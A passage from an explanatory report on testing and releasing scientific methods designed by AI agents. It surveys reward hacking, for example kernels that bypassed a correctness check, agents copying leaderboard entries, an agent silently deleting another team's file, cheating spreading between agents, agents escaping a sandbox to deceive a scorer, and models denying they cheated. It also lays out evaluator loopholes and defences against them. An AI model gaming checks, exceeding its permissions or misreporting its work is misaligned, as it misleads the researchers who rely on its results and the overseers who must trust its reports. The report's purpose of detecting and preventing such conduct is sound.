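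Training data are harder to control, and may include the test data, the published answers or discussions of what works on a benchmark. Public databases list the known motifs of many proteins, so a motif-finding program that contained such a list could score well on those proteins without being able to find a new motif. DALE's published steps include no such list, and anyone can check the code. It is harder to rule out that information about these proteins in the training data influenced the model's design choices.

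An agent with web access can also look up information about the benchmark. The candidate programs in Smith's ablation could not use the internet, but the agents that wrote them could. These agents looked things up 3 to 14 times per run on average, mainly the known motifs of the proteins in the benchmark and descriptions of standard algorithms. During DALE's development, the agent had also received feedback on when its motif was much longer or shorter than STREME's, so it was learning from its own baseline.

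A more serious leak affected the single attempts. In two runs, the agent read the study's leaderboard and submitted a copy of a program that had already done well. Smith found this in an audit and deleted all 36 runs from that period. If he had missed it, the single attempts would have looked better than they were.

To reduce these risks, researchers can cut off the agent's internet access or record every page it opens, and keep test data and past results where it can't read them. They can also use data created after the model's training ended. Xu and colleagues added ten contests held between April and September 2026, after Claude Sonnet 4.6's knowledge cutoff. Newer data offers little protection if the agent can search the web for the solutions.

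### Predicting results that nobody has yet

The strongest safeguard against both selection and leakage is a prospective test, where people fix the program first and collect the test data afterwards. Because the data don't exist when the program is fixed, the model can't have memorised them and researchers can't have chosen the program for doing well on them. Google's live flu forecasts passed a test of this kind.

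Biologists have organised similar tests for decades. In the CASP competition, teams predict the shapes of proteins before the measured structures become public, and independent assessors score the predictions. Norel's co-author Gustavo Stolovitzky helped create the DREAM challenges, in which organisers set the assessment and developers submit their methods.

DALE could go through such a test fairly easily. Smith would publish the exact version in advance, along with the settings for STREME and MEME. When a laboratory next measured where some previously unstudied proteins attach to DNA, preferably in another type of cell, someone else would run all three programs and report every result. The test might take months, and its results would apply only to that version of DALE. If an agent then used them to improve the program, the new version would have to be tested on new proteins.

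## Preventing agents from cheating on the evaluation

Testing on new data exposes overfitting, where a program works well only on the examples used in its search. It is less reliable for catching reward hacking, where a program gets a high score without doing the task. A program that exploits a loophole in the evaluator will score just as well on new data if the same evaluator is used.

Suppose a search for cell counters produces four programs, and a count is correct if it is within 5% of the technician's. Their results might look like this:

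| Program | Search images | New images, same evaluator | New images, separate evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 88% | 86% | 86% |
| Overfitted | 96% | 74% | 74% |
| Contains a list of the search images' correct counts | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Takes the answers from the evaluator | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The overfitted program still counts cells, and a laboratory with similar images could use it, but the last two programs don't count cells at all. The one with the list is close to overfitting, since it has in a sense fitted its data perfectly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, uses the code to tell the two apart. A program is cheating if it names specific test inputs, but not if it uses a general formula that happens to fit the tests.

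Agents that had to speed up real software both exploited the evaluation system and overfitted the tests, according to *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*.

### Fast programs that skipped the check

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on a graphics processor. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the company reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, a standard library.

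Other people then ran the kernels, and one user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. After these tests, Sakana acknowledged in a statement, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. The exploit had let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

The flaw did not affect every kernel, but it made the headline figures unreliable. Searches for speed are especially vulnerable to this problem because a correct kernel has to do a certain amount of work, which limits how fast it can be. Without a working correctness check, the search will select the candidate that does the least work, because it runs fastest.

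### Gaps between the grid points

Evaluators in mathematics can have loopholes too. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" in tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Some loopholes came from evaluators that relied on answers from cheap language models. Others arose when a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at separate points.

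To illustrate the second kind, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks eleven points:

```
required:  f(x) ≥ 0 for every x from 0 to 1
checked:   f(x) ≥ 0 at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1

candidate: f(x) = 1 − 3·sin²(10πx)

at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ...     f(x) =  1    passes
at x = 0.05, 0.15, ...      f(x) = −2    breaks the requirement
```

Checking more points would expose this function, but a later candidate could oscillate faster. A better evaluator also uses the function's maximum slope. If the slope never exceeds L in either direction and the checked points are a distance h apart, the function can fall at most L × h / 2 below its value at the nearest checked point. The evaluator should therefore require a value of at least L × h / 2 at every checked point. Here L is 30π, or about 94, and h is 0.1, so the function would need a value of about 4.7 at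 each point. Its value is 1, so it fails. This rule works for any function whose maximum slope the evaluator can calculate.

Georgiev and colleagues also found that searches could drift towards trivial solutions, which satisfy the evaluator but are uninteresting. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also used AlphaEvolve, leaves the mathematician to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

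### How often agents cheat

Loopholes are common even in published benchmarks. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. Leading models could hack 323 of them, or 16%, when given only the task description.

Whether agents use such loopholes depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report it.

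| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The small differences mean little because the uncertainty is large. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers.

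The scenarios are not searches for methods, so the rates in such searches may be different. But even a rate of 0.8% would matter in a long search. Suppose the evaluator has a loophole and each of 1,000 candidate programs independently has a 0.8% chance of exploiting it. About eight would exploit it, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 3,000. Since a program that exploits the loophole can often outscore one that doesn't, the search may well return one of those eight as its best program.

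### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid's November 2026 study used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions prohibited writing code to get around the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which usually included whether the system had accepted it.

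These results come from several of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An unmarked cheat, and a teammate's warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning | 82% |

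The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where it showed other agents how to pass the faulty test.

This matters for teams of agents that build methods together, because a search archive resembles Vaid's shared record. If a cheat scores highly, the archive keeps it and the model receives it as an example of success. Requiring programs to pass hidden tests before they enter the archive, as Vaid recommends for shared records, can reduce this risk. Removing rejected cheats from anything the agents can read also seems sensible, though Vaid did not test this.

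Agents should also be able to report a faulty evaluator before anyone relies on its scores. When the record contained one unmarked cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody had warned them, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Starting new tasks in new sessions may also help. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

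These percentages probably don't apply to method search, because no program could pass every test in Vaid's problems without cheating, whereas an agent improving a cell counter can usually raise its score without cheating. About 80% of the agents also ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Whether agents cheated also depended on the problem. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the code of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough for cheating to spread to 30% of agents on the first problem. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

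### Seven defences

The defences below are in the order a team would set them up or use them. Most do nothing about overfitting, so the team still needs held-out data.

| Defence | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the evaluator and answers out of the agent's reach | Changes to the scorer, copied answers | Programs that exploit a badly chosen score |
| Isolate each run | Solutions found online or in other runs | Solutions the model remembers from training |
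| Recompute scores with a second evaluator | Flaws in the first evaluator's code | Mistakes that both evaluators share |
| Reject impossible or empty outputs | Results that no correct program could give | Wrong results that look plausible |
| Read the winning code | Stored answers, special cases, skipped steps | Subtle tricks, especially in long programs |
| Inspect sudden jumps in the score | A cheat that pays off all at once | A cheat that raises the score gradually |
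| Log every candidate | When a cheat began and which programs inherited it | Anything that nobody looks for |

#### Separating the agent from the answers

For the cell counter, the first defence means giving the program only the images. A separate process, which neither the agent nor its program can read or change, then compares the program's counts with the technician's. The agent can receive error messages as long as they do not reveal the answers. This does not stop the program that always prints "200", the typical number of cells.

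Isolating agents can change their results a great deal. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain studied Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software bugs that programmers have already fixed. In 63% of its successes, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Its score dropped sharply when Jain's team closed off the projects' histories and restricted internet access. The copied leaderboard program in Smith's motif-finding study showed that runs also need protection from one another.

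A sandbox (a closed environment for running agents) can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from one during a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. This is a reason to monitor connections between runs as well as block them.

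#### Checking the score and the output

A second evaluator is most useful if someone else writes it from the task description, without copying the first evaluator's code. The people who independently timed Sakana's kernels in effect acted as a second evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues made a similar check on sets of points that AlphaEvolve had constructed. Another AI system derived a formula for the sets' sizes, and the researchers compared it with the actual sizes in several cases. A second evaluator would not help if the measure itself were wrong, and it can have bugs of its own.

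An easier check is to run a program several times on the same input and compare the outputs. Wafer, a company that evaluates AI-written kernels, found a kernel that silently read from the wrong part of memory. Its output changed between runs, so a test that required exactly the same output each time exposed it. This test cannot detect a program that is wrong in the same way every time, and it would reject a correct random sampler unless the tester fixed the random seed.

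Some results are impossible whatever the program does. If a kernel has to read 8 gigabytes from memory, and the processor can read 2,000 gigabytes per second, the kernel needs at least 4 milliseconds. An evaluator should automatically reject a reported time of 0.1 milliseconds. This check catches only some cheating, because a false time of 5 milliseconds would still pass. The scores above 1 in Smith's search, which came from programs that failed on held-out data, were a similar warning.

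#### Reading the code and the logs

People should read the winning program because agents' own accounts are unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. But Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and language-model judges can also be unreliable. That benchmark instead plants loopholes whose use a program can detect. A team could do the same before a search to find out how readily its agent exploits them.

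Reviewers can start by reading the work behind any sudden jump in the score. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a model in training at the AI company Poolside whose score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put it ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, so the team suspected a hack, and soon found that the test environments still contained the projects' histories. Real discoveries can also cause jumps, so a team should investigate a jump before rejecting the program.

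Researchers can use complete logs to trace a cheat back to its first appearance, but finding it can be hard. Meta's HackBench contains 169 logs from research agents, with an average of 264 commands each, and typically only one command in a log is part of a cheat. The best model at locating these commands, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100 (杨, 2026, *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*). A model would get about that score if it found 65% of the cheating commands and 65% of the commands it flagged were cheats. Researchers inserted the cheats in 128 of the logs, so natural cheats may be easier or harder to find.

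The US standards agency NIST (2025) encourages evaluators to search their logs for cheating and share what they find. People confirmed every case of successful cheating that NIST reported, but it acknowledges that its detection tool may have missed others.

### Can anyone close every loophole?

One objection is that this work never ends. After a team fixes one loophole, the next search finds another, and more capable agents will find ones that nobody has thought of. Zhong and colleagues describe the usual response to hackable benchmarks as manual and reactive. They propose automating it with a "hacker–fixer loop" that alternates between attacking an evaluator and repairing it. The loop should find many loopholes before a real search does, but it cannot show that none remain.

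Some repairs close several loopholes at once. Moving the answers to a machine that the agent cannot reach prevents every method of reading them from the agent's own machine, and the slope rule excludes a whole class of functions. Such repairs can reduce the number of loopholes, even if nobody can prove that none remain.

A final test can expose a cheat that no one foresaw. A program that exploits a bug in the evaluator used during the search gains nothing from that bug when someone else runs it on new data with different scoring code, so users see its real performance. This works only if the final test doesn't share the weakness that the program exploited. For example, if the images in both the search and the final test contain about 200 cells each, a program that always prints "200" will pass both.

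An independent test after the search also can't prevent wasted work. If a cheat appears at candidate 300 of 1,000 and most later candidates descend from it, the team may have wasted 70% of its budget. The team can reduce that loss by running the leading program through a second evaluator about every 50 candidates, using selection data so that the final test data stays untouched. If the leader fails, the team can use the log to find the last program that didn't cheat and restart the search from there.

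## Deciding whether a method is ready for others to use

A program can beat the baseline in a fair test and still be unfit to release. Suppose someone who didn't help write the cell counter scores it on images from another laboratory, and it does well. That result doesn't show whether the program installs on other computers, whether its licence lets other people use it, or who will repair it when a microscope maker changes the format of its image files. How much these questions matter depends on what people will use the program for.

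### Five grades of use

No official scale exists, but these grades are a reasonable rule of thumb. Each grade requires the evidence in its own row and in all the rows above it.

| Use | Who would notice a mistake | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Private exploration | The person running it, who looks at every result | A few cases with known answers |
| A result in one paper | Reviewers and readers, if they have the code | Public code and data, and the same analysis with a second method |
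| A shared package | Users, who may not know how the program works | Tests on other laboratories' data, stated limits, a clean installation, a steward |
| The default in a field | Hardly anyone, because few people run an alternative | A neutral comparison, a second implementation, a prospective test |
| Clinical or regulatory use | Possibly a patient | A prospective study where people will use it, a fixed version, monitoring, and legal approval where necessary |

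The amount of testing should also grow with the amount of use. If a method fails on a share *f* of datasets, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without failing is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

```
(1 − f)^n = 0.05,  so  f ≈ 3 / n

   30 datasets, no failures:   f could still be about 10%
  300 datasets, no failures:   about 1%
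3,000 datasets, no failures:   about 0.1%
```

A biologist who runs a program on 20 datasets and inspects every result can tolerate a 10% failure rate, or about two failures. At that rate, a program used by default on 100,000 datasets a year would fail about 10,000 times, and nobody would check most of those failures. The formula also assumes that the test datasets resemble the users' own, which is often the weaker assumption.

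Software tends to move up these grades without anyone deciding that it should. Li and colleagues note that many programs began as prototypes for a single paper and became infrastructure for a field, partly because funding and hiring reward new results more than maintenance. Agents make prototypes much easier to produce, so a release should state the highest grade supported by evidence.

### A record to go with the program

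Users of a conventional package can ask its developer why it works as it does. When an agent designed the program, the session is over and the person who ran the agent may not know the reasons, so a written record has to explain them. The record below, the program it describes (TallyCell), and all the results are invented.

| Item | Entry for TallyCell 1.0 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Problem and scope | Count round, stained cell nuclei in images with up to 400 of them |
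| Prompts | Full text in the repository, including summaries of two published counters |
| Model and version | "Model X 4.2", used October 3–5, 2026 |
| Candidates tried | 1,200 in three searches, one of them abandoned; 6 finalists |
| Evaluator | Code in the repository. A count is correct within 5% of the technician's. Rewritten once, after a candidate printed the same number for every image |
| Data | Laboratory A: 50 images for the search, 50 for selection. Laboratories B and C: 100 test images each. No slide appears in two sets |
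| Best search score | 48 of 50 images |
| Final test, run once | Laboratory B: 87 correct, old counter 81. Laboratory C: 74 correct, old counter 79 |
| Known failures | Counts too few nuclei in dense clumps; unreliable on blurred images |
| Licence | MIT; a search for similar public code found no close match |
| Human reviewers | One team member read all the code; one outside image analyst reviewed the method |
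| Steward | Laboratory A's imaging unit, two named people, funded until the end of 2027 |

If all 1,200 candidates were equally good and each got 80% of images right in the long run, the top scorer would typically get 48 of the 50 search images right by luck. TallyCell's score of 48 is therefore no evidence that it is better than the other candidates.

Reporting every test result matters just as much. If only laboratory B's results were reported, TallyCell would appear six percentage points better than the old counter. Across both laboratories, TallyCell got 161 images right and the old counter got 160. It would be reasonable to share TallyCell as an alternative for images like laboratory B's, but these results don't justify making it the default.

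Users need the TallyCell program itself, because nobody can recreate it from the prompts and model version. Running the same search again would probably produce a different program, and companies withdraw old models. The prompts and model version are for people who want to judge how the team chose the program or trace a fault back through the search.

### Checks by people outside the project

The simplest outside check is a clean installation, in which someone follows the instructions exactly on a computer that has never run the program. Agents often install missing software as they work, so the machine where the program was written may contain something that the instructions omit. CRAN, the main public repository for packages in the statistical language R, automates part of this check. Developers have to run a standard set of checks before submitting a package, and CRAN runs checks on its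 own machines. These checks show that the package installs and its examples run, but not that its answers are right.

Next, outsiders rerun the published test. With the same code and data, they should get the same numbers, apart from any randomness the record explains. If they don't, the record probably leaves out a setting or a manual step. Outsiders can then try the program on their own data, which also tests the claim about scope.

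A second implementation is a more demanding check. A programmer who has not seen the code writes the method again from its written description, and both programs run on the same data. For example, the description of the home-made motif finder that counted every TGACGTCA site twice would say that it counts the sites on both strands. A second programmer would quite likely count each site once, so the two programs would disagree and somebody would have to find out why. A disagreement can also expose a vague description. DALE, the agent-made motif finder, ranks motifs partly by "how distinctive" they are, and nobody could program that without the exact formula. The second programmer should be a person, or at least a different model.

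The same exercise can help with copyright. pyOpenSci, a group that reviews scientific Python packages, worries that models sometimes reproduce other people's code without the attribution that the licence requires. Its policy announcement, *Navigating LLMs in Open Source* (Wasser, Brown and colleagues, 2025), suggests that one person study the model's suggestions and another write the code from a high-level description. Doing this carefully checks the method and makes the program's origin clearer.

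Finally, a specialist should review the method and try to explain why it works.

### Is an explanation necessary?

There is a good case for accepting a method without an explanation of why it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. A large test measures what users care about. An explanation can be persuasive but wrong, and language models easily write persuasive ones.

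A test covers only the conditions in which someone ran it, but an explanation of how the method works can help predict what happens in other conditions. ERA's best single-cell program first applies ComBat, which removes differences between batches of data. If one laboratory measured only healthy tissue and another only diseased tissue, those differences include the effects of the disease, so ComBat may remove what the biologists want to study. A specialist who understands this step can foresee the problem, but a high average score on a benchmark would not reveal it unless some of the datasets had the same design.

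This also suggests that a good explanation should predict where the method will fail or which part of the code is responsible for the gain, and that someone should then test the prediction. The ERA researchers ran this kind of test when they edited the ComBat step by hand.

An explanation of a method matters less when users can check its individual answers. The network that AlphaEvolve improved proposes settings for a power grid, and an operator can test every proposal against the grid's physical limits before using it, so nobody needs to know why the network suggested it. Users can't check the estimates of a program that measures how fast an epidemic is spreading in this way, and they will apply it to diseases that weren't in its tests. A default method or clinical tool of that kind should have both strong test results and a tested account of when it fails. If nobody can give such an account,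 the tool needs a narrower scope and continuous monitoring, as new drugs do.

### What journals and repositories require

Several organisations that accept research software have recently written rules on using AI. The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS) reviews programs and publishes short papers about them. It permits AI for most purposes, but authors must disclose which tools and versions they used, where they used them and what kind of help the tools gave. They must also confirm that people reviewed and validated all the AI's work and made the main design decisions. An incomplete disclosure can lead to rejection or a report to the author's institution.

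JOSS has also changed which projects it considers. It used to expect roughly three months of a developer's work. Arfon Smith explains in *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future* (2026) that AI can now sometimes produce the same code in three days or even three hours. Since January, JOSS has looked instead for design decisions, good development practice, and evidence that researchers use the software or soon will. A project that began in private needs at least six months of public history, with releases and public discussion of problems. Six months gives users time to find bugs, but it is only a proxy for readiness, and an agent could produce a busy-looking history. The rule also delays the publication of good methods in JOSS, although their developers can deposit the code in a public archive and have it cited in the meantime.

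rOpenSci, which organises volunteer reviews of R packages, kept its scope unchanged and still accepts early-stage software. rOpenSci's *Software Review in the Era of AI* (2026), published on February 26, asks authors to describe their use of AI and confirm that they have carefully reviewed the output. Its editors do not want review to become a service in which volunteers "validate largely AI-generated software", and they may consider whether a package has enough human input to be worth reviewing. rOpenSci's *News mars 2026* (2026) adds that a bot now lists the five most similar R packages for every submission. That is a quick first search for prior art, though it would miss a method that exists only in Python or in a paper.

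In its policy of November 18, 2025, pyOpenSci asks authors to disclose AI use in the package's README file and at the top of the relevant code files. People must review, edit and test the code before they submit it. Wasser and colleagues consider the copyright risk lower for refactoring and routine utilities and higher for algorithm implementations, for which they advise developers to learn from the model and then write their own version. Few agent-made methods would be written that way, since the agent delivers the algorithm implementation itself.

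Bioconductor, which distributes R packages for genomics, treats AI-written code like code from another project. Its *AI policy and Third Party Code*, from May 28, 2026, requires contributors to disclose the source of any non-trivial portion, make sure the licence allows redistribution, and take responsibility for maintaining it. CRAN's general policy, as of August 2026, does not appear to distinguish between human and AI code. It requires packages to be "of publication quality" and make a non-trivial contribution, and CRAN may remove packages that their maintainers do not keep working.

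Acceptance by CRAN is weak evidence that a method is ready. Rickert (2026), in *New CRAN Packages*, found that 40 of the 323 packages added in May had no README, no long-form guide and no link to a code repository. Some may have documentation elsewhere, or exist only to support other packages. A user could hardly find out what the rest were for.

The preprint server arXiv accepts papers, including those that introduce methods, and relies on penalties to deter careless use of AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced in May a one-year ban for authors who clearly had not checked a model's output. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" (FlowingData, 2026), such as citations of papers that do not exist or leftover notes from the model, like an instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). A well-edited paper about a faulty method would show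 none of these signs of carelessness.

On October 1, arXiv also limited every author to two submissions a month. 闻乐 (2026) reports that rejected papers count towards the limit. At that rate, one person would need 30 years to submit OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

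| Organisation | Disclosure of AI use | Human responsibility | Largely AI-generated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| JOSS | Tools, versions, where and how | Authors validate everything and make the main design decisions | Ineligible if the AI made those decisions |
| rOpenSci | Description in the submission | Authors review all generated material | Editors may decide it has too little human input |
| pyOpenSci | In the README and code files | Authors understand, test and can maintain the code | No ban, but advice against it for algorithms |
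| Bioconductor | Source of any non-trivial portion | Contributor maintains the code | No separate rule |
| CRAN | No general requirement | Maintainer keeps the package working | No separate rule |
| arXiv | Significant use, by the standards of the field | Authors answer for all contents | Ban if they clearly didn't check it |

The organisations agree that a person must answer for the code, but disagree about whether a person must have designed it. DALE is a hard case because its developer designed the search, while the agent chose how the program picks its starting words and ranks its results. Read literally, JOSS's rule would exclude DALE however well it performed, while Bioconductor's would not exclude it if someone disclosed its origin and maintained it. JOSS awards academic credit, so it has a reason to ask what the authors contributed, but a biologist choosing a motif finder has much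 less reason to care.

These disclosure rules cover who wrote and reviewed the code, but not how many candidates the search tried, what the evaluator rewarded or how often the team looked at the test data. An author could follow all of them and still publish a method that scored well only by chance.

### Who looks after the code

A release also needs a steward, the person or group responsible for bugs, new versions and documentation. The projects in Li and colleagues' field report handled stewardship in several ways, with different consequences for users.

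Putting the changes into the existing project is usually best for users. The MHCflurry team replaced the ageing neural-network software its program relied on, changing nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files, and released the result as version 2.2.0. Users received an ordinary update and could keep their existing trained models. Another group also updated an existing project, but with a much smaller change, modernising how cyvcf2, a library for reading genetic variant files, is packaged.

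A rewrite can help even people who never switch to it. FastQC, which checks the quality of sequencing data, was originally written in Java. A version in the language Rust ran three times as fast. This showed that the program could be much faster, and the developers then achieved the same gain in the Java version, so the field did not have to choose between the two.

STAR's rewrite could not take this route as easily, because the original no longer has an active maintainer. The rustar-aligner group includes three members of scverse, a consortium that supports software for single-cell biology. A consortium is better placed to maintain software than one enthusiast, because it can continue after any one person leaves. But someone in it still has to understand the behaviour that the rewrite inherited from STAR.

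The Rust version of bayesm is a separate package, bayesm-rs. Its developers could therefore add new samplers without asking anyone, and people who rely on the original were not exposed to the agent's mistakes. But there are now two packages to maintain. A bug in the shared method has to be fixed in both, and a fix to one may never reach the other. A separate package makes sense for an experiment, or for a program that deliberately gives different results. For a faster program with the same results, it is better to follow Li and colleagues' advice and work with the existing maintainers.

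Those maintainers may refuse AI-written contributions. SciPy's *AI Policy* rules out any change the contributor cannot explain personally. Firedrake, a package for solving differential equations, accepts mechanical edits but is unlikely to accept code with a substantial scientific element because of the copyright risk, according to its *AI contribution policy*, last edited in February 2026. In April a maintainer of Biopython opened a discussion about AI contributions and was comfortable rejecting them outright in personal projects, though other contributors were more willing to accept them.

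Maintainers can reasonably refuse a contribution even when the code is good. Reviewing takes time, which they often give because it trains a future colleague. scverse's *AI policy* gives this as one purpose of its reviews, and warns that a model can submit a plausible-looking change every five minutes. nf-core's *Statement on AI*, from a community that builds analysis pipelines, asks contributors to keep changes as small and focused as possible. A 10,000-line rewrite from a stranger would not meet that request, so a project of this kind needs the maintainers' agreement before the agent starts.

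## What happens when unchecked methods multiply

A laboratory with a few weeks to spare can test one new method thoroughly, but some fields already have several hundred, too many for a laboratory to test that way. Research software had this problem long before AI agents.

### Research software before agents

Single-cell RNA sequencing, the technique behind ERA's batch-integration test, has an unusually good record of its tools because volunteers keep a catalogue called scRNA-tools. In *Over 1000 tools reveal trends in the single-cell RNA-seq analysis landscape*, Zappia and Theis (2021) counted 1,059 tools in September 2021, more than three times as many as in June 2018. Over 140 of them did some kind of integration. About two thirds weren't in any of the standard software repositories, and around a fifth had no clear licence.

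At that rate, Zappia and Theis expected more than 3,000 tools by the end of 2025. The scRNA-tools home page now gives 1,847, but this doesn't show that growth slowed. In May 2024 scRNA-tools stopped looking for new tools and began relying on people to submit them, so the true number is probably higher.

Many published tools are hard even to install. In *Challenges and recommendations to improve the installability and archival stability* (2019), Mangul, Mosqueiro and colleagues had students try to install 98 randomly chosen programs for analysing large biological datasets. When the students followed the instructions exactly, 57.1% of the installations failed. The students then spent another 70 minutes on average adding missing software and editing the code, but still could not install 28% of the programs within the two-hour limit.

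Scripts that accompany papers do worse. For *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2022), Trisovic, Lau and colleagues ran more than 9,000 R files that researchers had deposited in Harvard's public archive, and 74% failed on the first run. After a simple program repaired common faults, such as file paths that existed only on the researcher's own computer, 56% still failed. The team found no files that used R's testing libraries.

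Most of those researchers wrote their scripts for one analysis, so the 74% doesn't apply to packages meant for reuse. A script that stops with an error is also less dangerous than one that finishes with a wrong answer, because the user knows it failed.

### Growth since coding agents spread

The clearest recent evidence of growth comes from CRAN, whose maintainers publish quarterly figures. *CRAN growth* reports 546 new packages for April to June 2025, and *Changes on CRAN* (Hornik, Ligges and Zeileis, 2025) reports 590 for October to December. The R Works blog gives monthly counts of 323 for May 2026, 412 for June (*June 2026 Top 40 New CRAN Packages*, 2026) and 353 for July (*July 2026 Top 40 New CRAN Packages*, 2026).

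| Three months | New CRAN packages |
|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 546 |
| October–December 2025 | 590 |
| May–July 2026 | 1,088 |

Different people made these counts, but R Observatory's separate count supports them. *June 2026 in CRAN* (2026) reports 397 new packages for June, close to R Works' 412. By early August, R Observatory had counted 2,682 new packages for 2026, already more than the 2,150 that its *2025 in CRAN* reports for all of 2025.

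The timing suggests that agents are responsible, but doesn't prove it. Rickert, who compiles the R Works counts, only guesses that writing and submitting a package has become too easy. Coding agents were already popular in 2025, when the official figures barely changed. Total submissions to CRAN, which include updates to old packages, fell slightly, from 7,476 in the second quarter of 2025 to 7,066 in the fourth. If agents caused the jump, it was the better agents of 2026 that did so.

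### Users spread over similar tools

When many programs do the same job, each has fewer users to find its bugs. Suppose biologists run 1,000 analyses a year, and a program has a bug that slightly distorts every result, but only one result in 500 looks odd enough for the user to investigate. If all the biologists use that program, they find the bug after about six months and 500 distorted results.

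Now suppose the biologists split equally among 20 rewrites of the program, each with a different bug. Each rewrite is used for 50 analyses a year, so its bug lasts about ten years. By then the 20 bugs have distorted 10,000 results.

Li and colleagues call this a serious risk when rewrites are easy to produce. They also warn that reviewers may split their attention among so many versions that none becomes safe to use, even if the same effort would have been enough for one version. There are already signs of overlap. Besides the RustQC project in their own report, they list two other groups, Fulcrum Genomics and the Huang Laboratory, that have written quality-control tools for sequencing data in Rust. They don't say how many programs more than one group has rewritten.

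### Reviewers with less time for each method

Rickert's work shows how growth affects the people who sort through new software. He picks 40 interesting packages every month. When there were about a hundred to choose from, he could look at every package's web page and try a few of the packages in about a day. He compares himself to a hamster on a wheel now that there are three or four times as many.

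Formal review is under similar pressure. When JOSS narrowed its scope in January, it applied the new rules to papers already in its backlog. Arfon Smith apologised to authors whose papers might now be ineligible after a long wait, and explained that volunteer reviewers needed clear criteria. rOpenSci worries that reviews will become inconsistent. If authors declare that an AI tool wrote all the tests, one reviewer may ignore the tests while another studies them closely. Two packages could then both be approved after very different amounts of checking.

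With less checking, approval is weaker evidence that a method is better. In the next illustration, 10% of 1,000 new methods are truly better than the existing one. A weak test passes 80% of the better methods and 30% of the rest. A stricter test passes the same 80% but only 5% of the rest.

| Test | Better methods that pass | Other methods that pass | Share of passing methods that are better |
|---|---|---|---|
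| Weak | 80 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 80 / 350 = 23% |
| Weak, repeated independently | 64 of 100 | 81 of 900 | 64 / 145 = 44% |
| Strict | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 80 / 125 = 64% |

Most of the methods that pass the weak test are no better than the old one, because so many such methods were tested. Repeating the weak test helps a good deal, but only if the second test doesn't share the first one's flaws.

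Ten times as many methods of the same average quality would leave these percentages unchanged, but users would have ten times as many to sort through. If the extra methods are worse, the percentages fall. With 10,000 methods and still only 100 better ones, 3,050 would pass the weak test, and under 3% of those would be better. Even among methods that passed the strict test, only 14% would be better.

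### Choosing the method that gives the wanted result

A large choice of methods can also produce false findings about nature. Suppose a biologist is looking for an effect of a drug on a gene, and there is none. A standard statistical test at the 5% level will nevertheless report an effect one time in 20. If the biologist makes 20 independent analyses, the chance that at least one reports an effect is

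```
1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64
```

The biologist could then publish that one analysis. Readers would see a single test with a respectable result and have no way of knowing about the other 19.

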